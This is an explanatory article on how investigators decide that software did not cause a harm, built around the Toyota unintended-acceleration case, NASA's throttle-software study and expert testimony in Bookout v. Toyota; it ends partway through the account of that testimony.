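# How investigators can conclude that software or an AI model did not cause a harm

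## What does it mean to say that software did not cause a harm?

When a machine that runs on software injures someone, investigators have to work out what part the software played. Sometimes they reach a negative finding, which is a conclusion that a fault in the software or AI model did not cause the harm. This question arises for cars, aircraft and medical devices, and now for AI models.

Two official findings about Toyota show how hard such conclusions are to interpret. Between 2000 and 2010, US drivers filed about 3,000 complaints of unintended acceleration in the company's cars, meaning any acceleration that the driver did not purposely cause. Suspicion fell on the electronic throttle control, which uses sensors, a computer and a motor to open the engine's throttle in response to the accelerator pedal. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration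 Investigation* (2011) reported that the agency's engineers had not found these electronics to be a likely cause of the serious cases. Two years later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case* (2013), an Oklahoma jury found that electronic defects had caused a fatal crash. The car was a 2005 Camry, the model and year on which NASA's team had concentrated.

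One of the two statements may have been wrong, but they do not contradict each other. Explaining why requires some terms.

### Faults, failures, defects and causes

Suppose a bedside alarm clock has a mistake in its code for the start of summer time. The mistake is a fault, which is a flaw in a system's design, code, training or configuration, whether or not it has ever done damage. For most of the year it has no effect. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call such a fault dormant, and call it active once it produces an error, such as a wrong value inside the machine (*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*). On the last Sunday in March the clock holds the wrong hour, which is an error, and the alarm rings an hour late. The late alarm is a failure, an event in which a system does not do what it should. Many errors never cause a failure.

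"What it should" covers more than the written specification. Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a machine follows its specification exactly but the specification was inadequate. If the clock's designers never specified that it must handle the time change, they could truthfully report that the software performed as specified, even though the owner overslept.

Regulators define a defect more narrowly than a fault, so a finding of no defect does not mean that there is no fault. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates car safety in the United States. According to the National Academies' *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*, before NHTSA can call something a safety defect, it must prove both that substantial numbers of failures have come from it or are likely to, and that these failures pose an unreasonable risk to safety.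 The clock's fault would not meet the second condition, however many clocks had it.

A failure does not always cause the harm that follows it. If a software fault makes an alarm clock ring late and its owner misses a flight, the fault caused the loss. But if the airline had already cancelled the flight, the owner would not have flown even if the alarm had rung on time, so the fault made the clock fail without causing the loss.

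### Four claims that sound alike

Suppose a doctor prescribes a painkiller at 2.0 millilitres an hour. A nurse enters the rate into an infusion pump, a device that feeds a drug into a vein, and by morning the pump has been running at 20. The hospital's investigators might make any of four claims to clear the software.

1. *The investigators found no fault.* To support this they need only a record of what they did. They ran the pump's self-test, read some of the code and noticed nothing wrong. The claim would be just as true if they had spent five minutes on it.
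2. *The investigators found no fault that could produce this harm.* Now they have to say what a silent tenfold overdose requires: either the pump stored the wrong number or its motor ran faster than the stored number commanded, and in both cases no alarm sounded. Then they have to search the code and the hardware along each of those routes. They may turn up a dozen other faults, such as a clock that drifts, and the claim still stands.
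3. *Such a fault exists, but it did not act that night.* Say the investigators discover that the software drops the decimal point when someone types quickly, so that 2.0 becomes 20. More study of the code will not tell them whether this happened to this patient. They need a trace of the night itself. If a separate circuit logged every key press, and the log contains a 2 and a 0 with no decimal point between them, the software had no decimal point to drop.
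4. *No such fault exists.* This covers every sequence of keys and every internal state of the pump, including those that nobody has tried. The log of one night is nearly worthless here. The investigators need an argument about everything the software can do.

These claims are ordered by how far each one clears the software. A stronger claim does not always imply a weaker one, because a pump cannot both contain such a fault and be free of it. Statements about what investigators found describe their search, so they remain true even if the search was poor and missed a fault. Statements that a fault did not act, or does not exist, are about the pump itself, and even an excellent search can't guarantee that they are true. If investigators establish that the decimal-point fault stayed dormant during this overdose, they have cleared the software of causing it, but the pump should not go back on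 the ward because the fault could still harm the next patient.

Investigators must ask whether a fault can cause this kind of harm and whether it caused this particular harm. A fault that cannot cause such a harm did not cause this one, but a fault that can may still have played no part. Investigators at the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) illustrate this with an engine. Suppose that 51 per cent of the failures of one type of engine came from a particular manufacturing problem. That figure alone would not justify blaming the next failure on the same problem, because someone would still have to link the problem to that engine on that day. The bureau therefore tests whether each suspected factor existed and whether it had an influence. Some factors pass only the first test. After a Boeing 747 overran a runway at Bangkok in 1999, the bureau's investigators listed the lack of grooves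 in the runway surface as a safety problem but concluded that it had not contributed to the accident.

### Ruled out, unlikely, undetermined

Few investigations end in certainty, so the exact wording of a negative finding matters. "Ruled out" should mean that the evidence is incompatible with the fault having acted, as a trustworthy key log would be in the pump case. "Unlikely" is weaker and means that the evidence points away from the fault but doesn't rule it out. "Undetermined" means that the evidence is too thin to support any estimate.

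The ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* matches such words to probabilities, using a scale the bureau adopted from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. "Virtually certain" means 99 per cent or more, "likely" or "probable" 66 per cent or more, "unlikely" 33 per cent or less, "very unlikely" 10 per cent or less and "exceptionally unlikely" 1 per cent or less. The bureau presents these percentages as indications, not measurements.

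Many negative findings break the ATSB's rule that investigators should not use words from the low end of the likelihood scale to express a lack of evidence. If investigators cannot make a reliable estimate, the guidance tells them to say so. For example, if a pump's log is missing, they should report that they cannot tell whether the software failed, rather than call a software fault "unlikely".

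The same guidance warns against putting "not" in front of a probability word. "Not likely" could mean any probability up to 66 per cent, or it could be a synonym for "unlikely", which stops at 33. The NASA team's conclusion is ambiguous in the same way. Its engineers "did not find" that the electronics "are a likely cause" of large throttle openings. That sentence gives no figure, and the engineers were not using the Australian scale. They probably had a low probability in mind, since Michael Kirsch, who co-led the team, told the *Washington Post* that an electronic cause was "unlikely" though not impossible.

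"The most likely explanation" can also mislead, because it only ranks the candidates. If three explanations have probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 per cent, the first is the most likely but is still probably wrong. NHTSA used this phrase when it attributed many Toyota complaints to pedal misapplication, which is pressing the accelerator by mistake instead of the brake. The agency supported its view with evidence from crash recorders. The phrase alone would not have shown that the explanation was at least 50 per cent likely.

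A qualified finding can quickly lose its qualifications when officials repeat it. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* collected the statements made when the results came out. The NASA team had written that absence of proof "does not vindicate the system", because no reasonable amount of testing or analysis can prove electronics and software free of errors. NHTSA, which had commissioned the work, concluded that the system had no flaws that could "reasonably be expected" to cause the dangerous events. The Department of Transportation announced that NASA had found no electronic flaws *capable* of causing them, although the team had described two hypothetical ways in which it could happen. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood dropped the last qualification: "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed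 acceleration in Toyotas. Period." Without new evidence, officials had moved from saying that the investigators found no fault that could produce this harm to saying that no such fault exists.

### Why a user's mistake does not clear the machine

The usual way to decide whether a fault caused a harm is to ask whether the harm would have happened without the fault. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it as by far the dominant test of factual causation in English-speaking legal systems. The Australian bureau uses the same idea in its term "contributing factor", which covers anything without which the accident would probably not have happened or would probably have been less serious.

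A harm can have several but-for causes. Suppose that the nurse did type 20, and that the pump should have refused any rate above 5 but a software fault had disabled the limit. Preventing either the mistake or the fault would have kept the patient safe, so both caused the overdose, and the nurse's mistake does not rule out the software as a cause. Courts commonly hold each contributor fully liable in such cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In 1983 an Australian tribunal criticised the bureau's predecessor, which also investigated safety, for naming a pilot's action as the only cause of an accident and leaving out other contributing factors.

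A fault can also lead a person to make the mistake. In the 1980s, government engineers studied the Audi 5000 for NHTSA. Its owners had reported sudden acceleration far more often than owners of other cars. The engineers concluded that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. They also found that an electronic device for steadying the engine's idling speed was prone to defects that occasionally made the engine surge. The surges were too weak to explain the reported accelerations, but the engineers suspected that they had startled some drivers into pressing the accelerator when they meant to brake. This was speculation, and nobody confirmed it for any single crash. If the engineers were right, an electronic fault and driver error both contributed to the same accident. The National Academies committee that reviewed NHTSA's work accepted the agency's reasons for attributing many events to pedal misapplication,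 but added that such a conclusion should not end the search for vehicle features that had contributed to the mistake.

The but-for test can wrongly rule out a cause when something else would have been enough to produce the same harm. If two hunters fire at the same moment and each shot alone would have killed the victim, the victim would have died without either one of the shots, so the test finds that neither was a cause. The same happens if a pump had two independent faults, both active that night and each sufficient for the overdose. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed instead that a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that together sufficed for the result. Under this definition, each shot is a cause, and so is each fault. Avižienis and colleagues observe that later examination often finds that several coexisting faults caused a system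 failure, so an investigator who applies the but-for test to one fault at a time may wrongly rule out all of them.

In other cases the test counts too many things as causes. For example, a train driver arrives ten minutes late for work, so the train leaves ten minutes late and hits a bus at a level crossing. The collision would not have happened if the driver had been on time, but the ATSB would not list the lateness, because leaving late does not make a train more dangerous. Courts similarly use proximate cause to exclude some causes, asking whether the link between the act and the harm was too remote or too freakish to count. So people who agree on every fact about an accident can still disagree about whether the software was one of its causes.

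### Regulators, courts and safety investigators

A regulator looks for patterns across a whole fleet. NHTSA's investigators look for defects that present a demonstrable hazard, and according to the National Academies, the agency does not see it as part of its mission to "prove out" electronic systems. It closes some inquiries because the manufacturer has recalled the cars, and others because its investigators found no evidence of a defect. Finding no evidence of a defect does not establish what happened in any one car.

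A civil court, by contrast, decides who is liable for one event, and the party with the burden of proof generally has to show that its account is more likely than not. The Oklahoma jury ruled on a single crash. Earlier that month, Toyota had won a case in Los Angeles over the death of another Camry driver, the Los Angeles Times reported. NASA's engineers were judging a whole class of complaints. A fault that acts extremely rarely could be an unlikely explanation for thousands of complaints taken together and still have caused one crash, so the engineers and the jury could both have been right, though this doesn't establish that the evidence supported the jury's verdict.

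A safety investigation can leave a software fault off its list of contributing factors without finding that the fault did not contribute. Safety investigators aim to prevent further accidents, and the ATSB's *Purpose of safety investigations* states that apportioning blame is not one of the bureau's functions. Its investigators list a factor as contributing only if the probability that it contributed is at least about 66 per cent, a standard between the civil and criminal ones. A software fault with a 60 per cent chance of having contributed could therefore count as a cause in a civil court but not be on the bureau's list. The bureau might instead call it an "other factor that increased risk", a category that includes both factors that probably did not contribute and factors about which the investigators could not decide.

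For factors remote from the accident, the ATSB's test can be easier to meet than a civil court's. The ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* explains that the bureau judges each factor by its link to the next factor in the chain, whereas inquiries into responsibility usually judge it by its link to the accident itself. Three successive links, each 70 per cent likely, would all pass the bureau's test. If they are independent, the chance that the whole chain holds is about 34 per cent, which would not satisfy a civil court.

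Even officials who do not assign blame can disagree about the threshold. After a fatal air crash in Queensland in 2005, the coroner broadly commended the bureau's methods but questioned why "probably" should mean 66 per cent when investigators assess human behaviour (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008). The coroner also thought that issues of high and low relevance should not need the same level of proof.

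## What did NASA examine in Toyota's throttle system, and what did it conclude?

In February 2010, during hearings on Toyota's recalls, members of the US Congress asked NHTSA to study whether electronics or software could explain unintended acceleration in the company's cars. The agency already knew that some accelerator pedals stuck and that floor mats could trap others, and Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles for these two mechanical defects. To look for an electronic cause, NHTSA brought in NASA, whose engineers had experience investigating accidents involving complex systems. The study took ten months, and the department announced the results in 2011 (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2019).

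### What the complaints described

The engineers started with complaints that vehicle owners had sent to NHTSA. The agency received 426,911 complaints between 2000 and 2010, covering all makes. NASA classed 9,698 of them as unintended acceleration, though elsewhere the team counts 11,454 "possible" events. Toyotas accounted for 3,054 of the 9,698. Such reports are rare, at about one a year for every 100,000 vehicles, or one for every 1.4 billion miles driven.

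These counts are a poor measure of how often cars accelerated on their own, because complaints are voluntary and publicity prompts more of them. Complaints about Toyotas jumped in 2004, when the press reported an NHTSA investigation, and again around the recalls and hearings of 2009 and 2010. Complaints about other manufacturers' cars rose too. The team also checked whether complaints increased when Toyota replaced the mechanical throttle cable with electronics. They rose slightly for some models, didn't change for others and fell slightly for the rest, which is weak evidence against the electronics as the main cause.

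Six reviewers then sorted the 831 complaints about Camrys with electronic throttles, with at least three reviewers reading each complaint. Some complaints described normal behaviour, such as cruise control shifting to a lower gear on a hill. In others, the driver acknowledged that the pedal had been trapped. But the reviewers could not explain 540 complaints, which described strong acceleration that the brakes seemed unable to control.

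For the electronics to have caused those 540 events, the throttle would have had to open more than 25 degrees beyond its idle position. The team based this threshold on braking performance. Power brakes use engine vacuum to multiply the driver's effort, and a wide-open throttle weakens that vacuum, so a driver who pumps the brake pedal soon uses up what is stored. NHTSA's tests on a 2005 Camry showed that below roughly 25 degrees, the brakes could still slow the car adequately after the stored vacuum was gone. Smaller openings therefore did not fit complaints that the brakes had failed to hold the car.

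In the typical complaint, the acceleration came without warning, lasted seconds or minutes, left no diagnostic trouble code (the record a car's computer stores when it detects a malfunction) and never happened again. So the engineers looked for a cause that could open the throttle wide, leave no trouble code and not recur.

### How the throttle system works

An engine's throttle is a valve that controls how much air enters. In older cars a cable pulls it open when the driver presses the accelerator. In the 2005 Camry, electronics do the same job in several steps:

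1. Two sensors measure the position of the accelerator pedal. Each produces a voltage that rises as the driver presses, and the second voltage normally stays 0.8 volts above the first.
2. A monitor processor converts both voltages to digital values and passes them to the main processor.
3. The main processor checks that the two values are consistent and works out how far to open the throttle. It also takes account of requests from cruise control and of the air the engine needs to idle.
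4. The main processor sends electrical pulses to a motor that turns the valve. Two more sensors measure the valve's angle, and the processor corrects the motor until the angle is right.
5. The same processor controls fuel and ignition. Without the right fuel and spark, extra air would not make the engine more powerful.

Only the pedal can command the throttle to open fully without any limit. The software restricts cruise control to a gentle acceleration of 0.06 g and the idle-speed function to a throttle opening of about 15 degrees.

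Both processors have to be working for the motor to receive power. If the motor loses power, springs return the valve to 6.5 degrees, a little above normal idle. The monitor processor looks for signs that the main processor or the throttle motor has malfunctioned, but it does not repeat the main processor's calculation to check the result.

The system has five fail-safe modes, which try to prevent a runaway car without stranding the driver in traffic.

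| What the system detects | What it does |
|---|---|
| One pedal sensor has failed | Enters "limp home" mode: uses the other sensor, opens the throttle by about 15 degrees at most, and closes it when the driver brakes |
| Neither pedal sensor is usable | Keeps the engine at idle |
| A throttle sensor or the motor has failed | Cuts power to the motor and controls engine speed through fuel and ignition |
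| The engine exceeds 2,500 revolutions per minute while either pedal sensor indicates a released pedal | Cuts off fuel until the engine slows |
| A processor has failed, or the valve is stuck and letting in too much air | Stops the engine |

The fuel cut in the fourth row is the broadest protection because it works no matter what opened the throttle. Even if the valve broke, the engine would slow down once the driver released the pedal. But the fuel cut works only if at least one pedal sensor correctly indicates that the pedal is up and the main processor carries out the cut. NASA found two theoretical causes of a large, undetected throttle opening, and each violates one of these conditions. Either both pedal signals falsely indicate a pressed pedal, or the main processor malfunctions.

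### How the team searched

The engineers presumed that the electronics contained a flaw and tried to find it. They had access to Toyota's designs, drawings, source code and engineers. They concentrated on the 2005 Camry because its parts resembled those of both earlier and later models. NHTSA also gave them six cars it had obtained from people who had complained.

None of Toyota's cars reproduced a large throttle opening on demand. The complaints also involved several types of pedal, throttle and computer, so no single batch of parts stood out. The team therefore decided that searching for manufacturing faults was not feasible, and it studied the design instead. It charted everything that might open the throttle, then tried to confirm or dismiss each item by analysis or test. It prioritized failures that would leave no trouble code.

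The team studied the software from mid-April to mid-August 2010, at first in Toyota's offices in Torrance, California, with interpreters and translation software to help with Japanese. It examined more than 280,000 lines of code in three main ways.

The engineers used three static analysis tools, which read source code without running it and flag suspicious patterns, such as a variable used before it is given a value. They also had to write some of their own checks and inspect code by hand, because Toyota followed its own coding standard and commercial tools are designed for common industry practice.

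Model checking systematically explores the possible orders of events in a program to find errors that depend on that order. A car's computer runs many tasks that can interrupt one another, and an error may appear only when one task interrupts another at a particular moment. The team used SPIN, a model checker that one of its members had developed. NASA's software appendix lists six areas that the engineers checked this way, including interrupt handling, the throttle motor's drive and the function that learns the pedal's resting position.

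The third method was simulation. The engineers modelled the throttle functions in Matlab, a mathematical modelling program, and compared the models with real hardware. In one test, they ran the idle-speed model through 258,048 combinations of inputs. The largest throttle opening it produced was 11.6 degrees, well short of 25 degrees. They also calculated the longest time that tasks could take to run, to see whether the processor might fail to finish them on time.

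The team reported that "with the tools utilized" it had found no software defect that could cause unintended acceleration by itself.

The six complaint cars showed no sign of the electrical faults that the pedal route requires. Because electromagnetic interference can disturb electronics without leaving a trace, the engineers also exposed the cars to radio fields of 100 to 250 volts per metre, compared with about 30 in typical certification tests. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none sped up. The engineers did open the throttle in a more artificial test, in which they separated the two pedal-signal wires from their bundle and injected strong electrical noise into both. When the noise was at 500 cycles a second, the rate at which the computer samples the signals, an engine in neutral reached 5,000 revolutions per minute. The team found nothing in the cars that could produce noise of that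 strength on those wires. The cars in these tests were from the 2002, 2003, 2004 and 2007 model years, none of which was the year whose software the team had studied.

NASA did find electronic faults that cause mild unintended acceleration. Adding 30 to 40 ohms of resistance to the throttle sensors' supply wire opened the throttle by about three degrees without storing a diagnostic code. A coolant sensor that wrongly indicated a freezing engine raised the engine speed by 2,000 revolutions per minute in neutral. NHTSA showed that a driver could hold a Camry still against a five-degree throttle opening with about ten pounds of force on the brake pedal. Such faults might explain complaints of surging or a fast idle, but they could not explain the 540 serious complaints.

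### Two pedal faults that match

If a fault raises the voltage from only one pedal sensor, the main processor detects the mismatch, stores a trouble code and enters limp-home mode. But if a second fault raises the other sensor's voltage by a similar amount, the processor cannot distinguish the faulty pair from a pressed pedal, because it accepts any pair in which the second voltage exceeds the first by 0.4 to 1.2 volts. The fuel cut does not operate, because neither sensor indicates that the pedal is up.

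David Gilbert, one of several outside critics whose theories NHTSA passed to the team, had proposed a double fault of this sort. NASA's engineers added resistances to the pedal circuits and confirmed that some pairs of faults could open the throttle all the way without storing a code. One pair would work with all three types of pedal Toyota had fitted to the Camry: a connection of 36 to 200 ohms between the first signal and the five-volt supply, and one of 34 ohms or less between the second signal and the supply.

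This would happen on the road only through an unlikely series of accidents. The faults must have the right resistances, because only about 7 per cent of the possible pairs of voltages would pass the processor's check and command a large opening, while 86 per cent would trigger a code. The faults must also involve the right wires. The pedal has six, which allows 21 simple faults (six breaks and fifteen shorts between two wires), and in most versions of the scenario only two of the 21 can produce this result. Both faults must normally occur within half a second of each other, or the first will trigger a code. In eight of the twelve versions that the team studied, pressing the pedal could also expose the faults. Finally, to match the complaints, both faults would have to disappear afterwards and leave the car working normally.

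The timing requirement is weaker for newer cars. From 2007, the Camry had pedal sensors that use magnets instead of sliding contacts. With these sensors, a short of roughly 130 to 200 ohms between the two signals can go undetected indefinitely before a second fault occurs. The team considered this sequence the most plausible of the double faults.

### The tin whisker

One owner who had complained to NHTSA still had the defective pedal from her 2002 Toyota. The engineers measured a resistance of only 248 ohms between the two signals, which should not have been connected. They took the pedal apart and found a tin whisker, a hair-like crystal that sometimes grows from tin-plated metal, joining the terminals of the two signals. The whisker was 1.9 millimetres long and less than two thousandths of a millimetre thick.

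The engineers then put a 248-ohm short into a 2005 Camry. When the short appeared during driving, the car stored a code, lit the warning light and went into limp-home mode, as it should. After the ignition was switched off and on again, a quick press of the pedal still produced limp-home mode, but with a slow press the throttle hesitated and then jumped open by about 15 degrees. It could then open fully if the driver kept pressing, and braking no longer closed it. After the battery was disconnected or the code cleared, neither the code nor the warning light returned, although the short was still there.

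Releasing the pedal always closed the throttle, so this short alone could not have caused the runaway acceleration in the serious complaints. But it removed some of the car's protection against a second fault. The same pedal contained a second whisker, about 1.5 millimetres long, which had grown from a five-volt terminal next to one of the signal terminals but had not touched anything. If it had reached the signal terminal, it might have caused the second fault required for the scenario. The engineers found whiskers in similar places in other pedals of this type that had not failed. The newer magnetic pedals were better protected, either by solid plastic or by a wider gap between the signals.

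This discovery makes the double-fault scenario less hypothetical, because one of the two faults had occurred naturally in a customer's car. But it also fits the team's main argument against the scenario, since the pedal had only that one fault, which was detected and left a trouble code.

### What warranty repairs should have shown

If double faults were opening throttles undetected across the country, many more cars should have had only one of the faults, or both with the wrong resistances or timing. Each of these cars should have stored a code, and many of the owners would have taken their cars to a dealer. The team therefore looked for such cases in the warranty repair records that Toyota had given NHTSA.

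NASA found few pedal repairs. Among roughly 24,000 warranty repair items for Camrys, 404 repair cases involved a trouble code for the accelerator pedal. These cases contained 348 codes that a short in the pedal signals could have caused. By comparison, there were 540 serious complaints. In the first 36,000 miles of driving, there were 249 pedal repairs and 305 complaints. If double faults had caused the complaints, there should have been far more repairs than complaints.

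The team did not calculate how many near misses to expect, but its percentages allow a rough estimate. If pairs of faults produced voltages at random, about twelve pairs would have triggered a code for every one that silently opened the throttle wide (86 divided by 7). At that ratio, 540 silent events would have come with about 6,600 codes, before counting any single faults. The true ratio could be quite different, since real faults do not spread evenly over all voltages, but it would have to be far lower to bring the expected number down to 348.

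The mileages are also evidence that worn or contaminated pedals did not cause the complaints. Complaints were most common in a car's first 10,000 miles. But repairs to pedals with sliding contacts, which accounted for 325 of the 348 codes, became more frequent as the cars aged, at least until the warranty ran out. If these pedal faults had caused the complaints, complaints and repairs should have risen together.

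This is good evidence that double pedal faults did not cause most of the serious complaints, but much weaker evidence that they caused none. The engineers described the comparison as "not proof". By the same rough ratio, 348 codes would be consistent with up to 28 silent double faults, which could easily go unnoticed among hundreds of complaints with other causes. The records are also incomplete, because owners stop making warranty claims when their cover expires. The team could not tell whether pedal repairs fell after 30,000 miles for that reason or because the sensors had become more reliable. In the newer magnetic pedals, some first faults leave no code, so the absence of codes is weaker evidence for those cars.

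A larger limitation is that the argument applies only to the pedal. Software can malfunction without a part breaking first, so there is no reason to expect hundreds of related repairs.

### A software malfunction that goes undetected

For software to have caused the serious events, the main processor would have had to open the throttle with the driver's foot off the pedal while doing almost everything else correctly. It would have had to keep supplying the right fuel and spark, or the engine would have faltered. It would also have had to skip the fuel cut, exchange normal data with the monitor processor and keep restarting its watchdog, a timer that resets the processor unless the software restarts it at regular intervals. A reset would have cut power to the throttle motor.

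The error would also have had to last. The software refreshes most sensor and control values at least every 16 milliseconds, so a single wrong value would normally disappear before the driver noticed anything. The team looked for places in the code where an error could arise, persist, open the throttle and avoid detection, and found none that met all four conditions.

The engineers also relied on two protections against memory corruption, which is an unwanted change to a stored value. The first was a circuit that corrects single wrong bits in memory. It guards against hardware errors but not against a bug that writes the wrong value, and later expert testimony disputed that the 2005 Camry had it. The second was mirroring, in which the software stores an inverted second copy of a value and uses a safe default if the two copies are inconsistent. Only some important values are mirrored.

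The evidence on software therefore differs in kind from the evidence on the pedal. The engineers could build a double pedal fault, observe its effects and then check whether cars on the road showed traces of it. According to NASA's summary of failure modes, they could not engineer a test for the software malfunction. They had no specific bug to reproduce, and such a malfunction might leave no trace. Their case against it rests on the protections they believed the system had and on a search of the code that found no cause. The strength of the evidence from that search depends on how likely it was to find such a bug if one existed, and the team did not estimate this.

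### Limits that the team acknowledged

The most serious gap was in the records. The engineers noted that neither the car nor a workshop had any way to recover what the software had been doing before an unintended acceleration. The 2005 Camry's event data recorder, which stores information about a crash, kept no data from before the impact. Even if the engineers had understood the code perfectly, they could not have determined what a particular car's computer did on a particular day.

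The team also left several things out of its study:

- It did not evaluate the standards and processes that Toyota used to manage hazards during design. Poor processes would not have proved that a dangerous bug existed, but they would have made one more likely.
- It could not observe signals inside the engine computer while it ran, and it excluded faults related to timing margins in the electronics.
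- It carried out most of its engineering analysis on the four-cylinder 2005 Camry. Software in other models and years received much less attention.

The team called a conclusion a "finding" if vehicle tests had validated it and complaints, repair records or physical evidence supported it. Even a real fault would be hard to report as a finding if it left no physical trace.

Toyota's own testing could not fill these gaps. The company reported 35 million miles of system-level tests between 2005 and 2010. At a rate of one complaint per 1.4 billion miles, it would have had to test 40 times as far to expect a single complaint.

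### What NASA concluded and what the government announced

NASA's engineers wrote that they found no proof that the electronics had caused the large throttle openings, but that this "does not mean it could not occur". They did not blame drivers for the unexplained complaints either. They accepted that pedal errors cause some unintended acceleration, but said the available data could not show how often. They also pointed to features that might stop a driver from regaining control. For example, some cars with a push-button ignition would switch off while moving only if the driver held the button for three seconds, and a frightened driver is more likely to jab at it.

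Kirsch accurately said in the U.S. Department of Transportation's announcement that NASA "found no evidence that a malfunction in electronics caused large unintended accelerations". LaHood made the stronger claim that no electronic cause existed, which the engineers had not established for either of the two theoretical causes they identified. They had shown that certain pairs of pedal faults would open the throttle, but that such pairs were probably rare or absent on the road. They had also searched the software for a bug and had not found one.

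The department's plans were more cautious than LaHood's words. NHTSA said it would consider requiring event data recorders in all passenger vehicles, along with systems that let the brake override the accelerator. It also planned to research the reliability of electronic controls. A brake override would help if the cause was a trapped pedal or a tin whisker. It would also help with a software bug if the override was sufficiently independent of the faulty processor.

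The National Academies committee that later reviewed the case concluded that NHTSA had been justified in closing its investigations. The agency also had evidence beyond NASA's work, including data from crash recorders. The committee was judging whether NHTSA, a regulator with limited resources that does not try to prove electronics are sound, had good reason to keep looking for a defect. The decision to stop could therefore be justified even if the software had an undiscovered fault.

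## Did the later expert testimony show that software caused a crash?

In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in Oklahoma in her 2005 Camry, with her friend Barbara Schwarz in the passenger seat. Bookout said the brakes did not stop the car on the exit ramp. She applied the parking brake, which left a skid mark of about 150 feet from one rear tyre and a much shorter one from the other. The car still crossed the road at the bottom of the ramp and hit an embankment, and Schwarz died of her injuries.

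*Bookout v. Toyota* went to trial in October 2013. *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (Koopman, 2014) describes it as the only case about the safety of Toyota's throttle software to have gone to trial by then. The recalls for floor mats and sticking pedals did not cover Bookout's car. Toyota's lawyers suggested that she had pumped the accelerator by mistake and pressed the brake too late. Since the car's event data recorder kept nothing from before the impact, the jurors had no record of which pedal she had pressed.

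The skid marks came from the parking brake. The plaintiffs' lawyers relied heavily on them as proof that Bookout was braking. The marks show that she was trying to stop by then, which is also compatible with Toyota's account, but not which pedal her foot was on.

The jury awarded $3 million, half to Bookout and half to Schwarz's estate. Toyota settled before the jurors could decide on punitive damages. On the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Verdict Form* for Bookout's claims, the jurors found for her on product liability and against her on the claim that Toyota had deceived her. They also found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard for her rights, but not with malice. The form does not mention software, and the jurors did not have to state which defect they had found or how it had caused the crash. Judging whether software caused it therefore requires looking at the evidence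 they heard.

### The two experts

The plaintiffs paid two software experts to testify. One was Michael Barr, a consultant on embedded software, which runs inside machines such as pacemakers and car engines. The slides he showed the jury, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, describe about 18 months of work on Toyota's source code. NASA's engineers had spent four months on the software. Barr, three colleagues from his firm, and other specialists read the code in a secure room in Maryland under confidentiality agreements. They had the throttle software for several models from about 2002 to 2010.

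Koopman, a professor of computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, saw many internal documents but no source code. He testified about the system's design and how Toyota had developed it.

### What NASA did not know

Barr told the jury that NASA's engineers had relied on wrong information about the car's memory and had never seen the software in one of its two processors. Some of the four points he raised are stronger than others.

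The clearest error in NASA's report is the statement, noted by Koopman, that the 2005 Camry had an error-correcting circuit in its main processor's memory. Barr testified that the car did not have this circuit, although Toyota had told NASA in an email that it did. A stray particle or an electrical disturbance could therefore flip a bit in that memory, and no hardware would correct it.

NASA's engineers had also relied on mirroring, in which the software keeps a second copy of a value. Barr wrote in his slides that NASA believed the software always mirrored critical variables. That probably overstates NASA's mistake, because its engineers described protection for only some important values. Barr found that the unmirrored values included the throttle command, which specifies how far the motor should open the valve, and the data that the operating system uses to select which parts of the software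 to run.

Barr also examined the stack, an area of memory where a program keeps temporary data while one function calls another. If the stack outgrows its space, it overwrites the data stored next to it, which in this car belonged to the operating system. Toyota had told NASA that the software used at most 41 per cent of the stack. Barr calculated 94 per cent of 4,096 bytes, which leaves about 250 bytes free. He said that Toyota had left out about 350 functions and the memory the operating system needs to switch between tasks.

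NASA's engineers had already found recursion, in which a function calls itself and uses more of the stack each time. They raised concern about an overflow in their report, but they did not know how small the margin was. Stack use of 94 per cent is not an overflow. Barr claimed that recursion could use up the rest, but his slides do not report a measured overflow.

Finally, NASA never received the source code of the monitor chip, the car's second processor. Koopman confirms that NASA's published software analysis covers only the main processor. A Toyota engineer testified that Toyota did not receive the monitor chip's code from its supplier either, so Toyota could not have reviewed it. Barr's team read the code and found that the chip would miss some malfunctions of the main processor.

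None of this identifies a bug that opened a throttle, but it weakens NASA's negative finding, which rested partly on these protections. At least one of them was missing, and the engineers could not examine the code behind another.

### How one stopped task could hold the throttle open

The Camry's main processor ran 24 tasks, which are separate pieces of software that take turns using it. The operating system kept one bit of memory for each task and ran the task only while that bit was set. The court kept the name of one task confidential, so the trial participants called it Task X. Barr's theory was that this task had stopped while Bookout was driving:

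1. A software bug or a hardware disturbance corrupts the memory and clears Task X's bit. The operating system stops running Task X, but the other tasks continue.
2. The throttle command freezes. Task X normally recalculates it every 8 milliseconds from the position of the accelerator pedal. Now the pedal has no effect, and a separate task keeps the throttle motor at the last commanded position. Other tasks go on supplying fuel and spark, so the engine stays powerful.
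3. The main processor's fail-safes do not respond. All five fail-safe modes, including the fuel cut, depend on Task X. Task X also stores most diagnostic trouble codes, so the car keeps no record of the problem.
4. The watchdog timer does not reset the processor. The software that restarts this timer runs separately from Task X and does not check whether Task X is still running.
5. The monitor chip does not intervene at first, because most of its checks cannot detect that the driver has released the accelerator. One check, the brake echo check, can detect that Task X has stopped, but only when the driver presses or releases the brake pedal.
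6. The driver pumps the brakes and uses up the stored vacuum. Koopman cites government tests in which drivers then needed an average of 175 pounds of force on the pedal to hold a car against a wide-open throttle. With vacuum they needed between 15 and 44 pounds.
7. When someone restarts the car, Task X runs normally again.

This theory is a partial answer to NASA's argument that many things would have to go wrong together. That combination would be extremely improbable if the failures were independent, but in Barr's account most of them result from a single event, so multiplying their probabilities would be a mistake.

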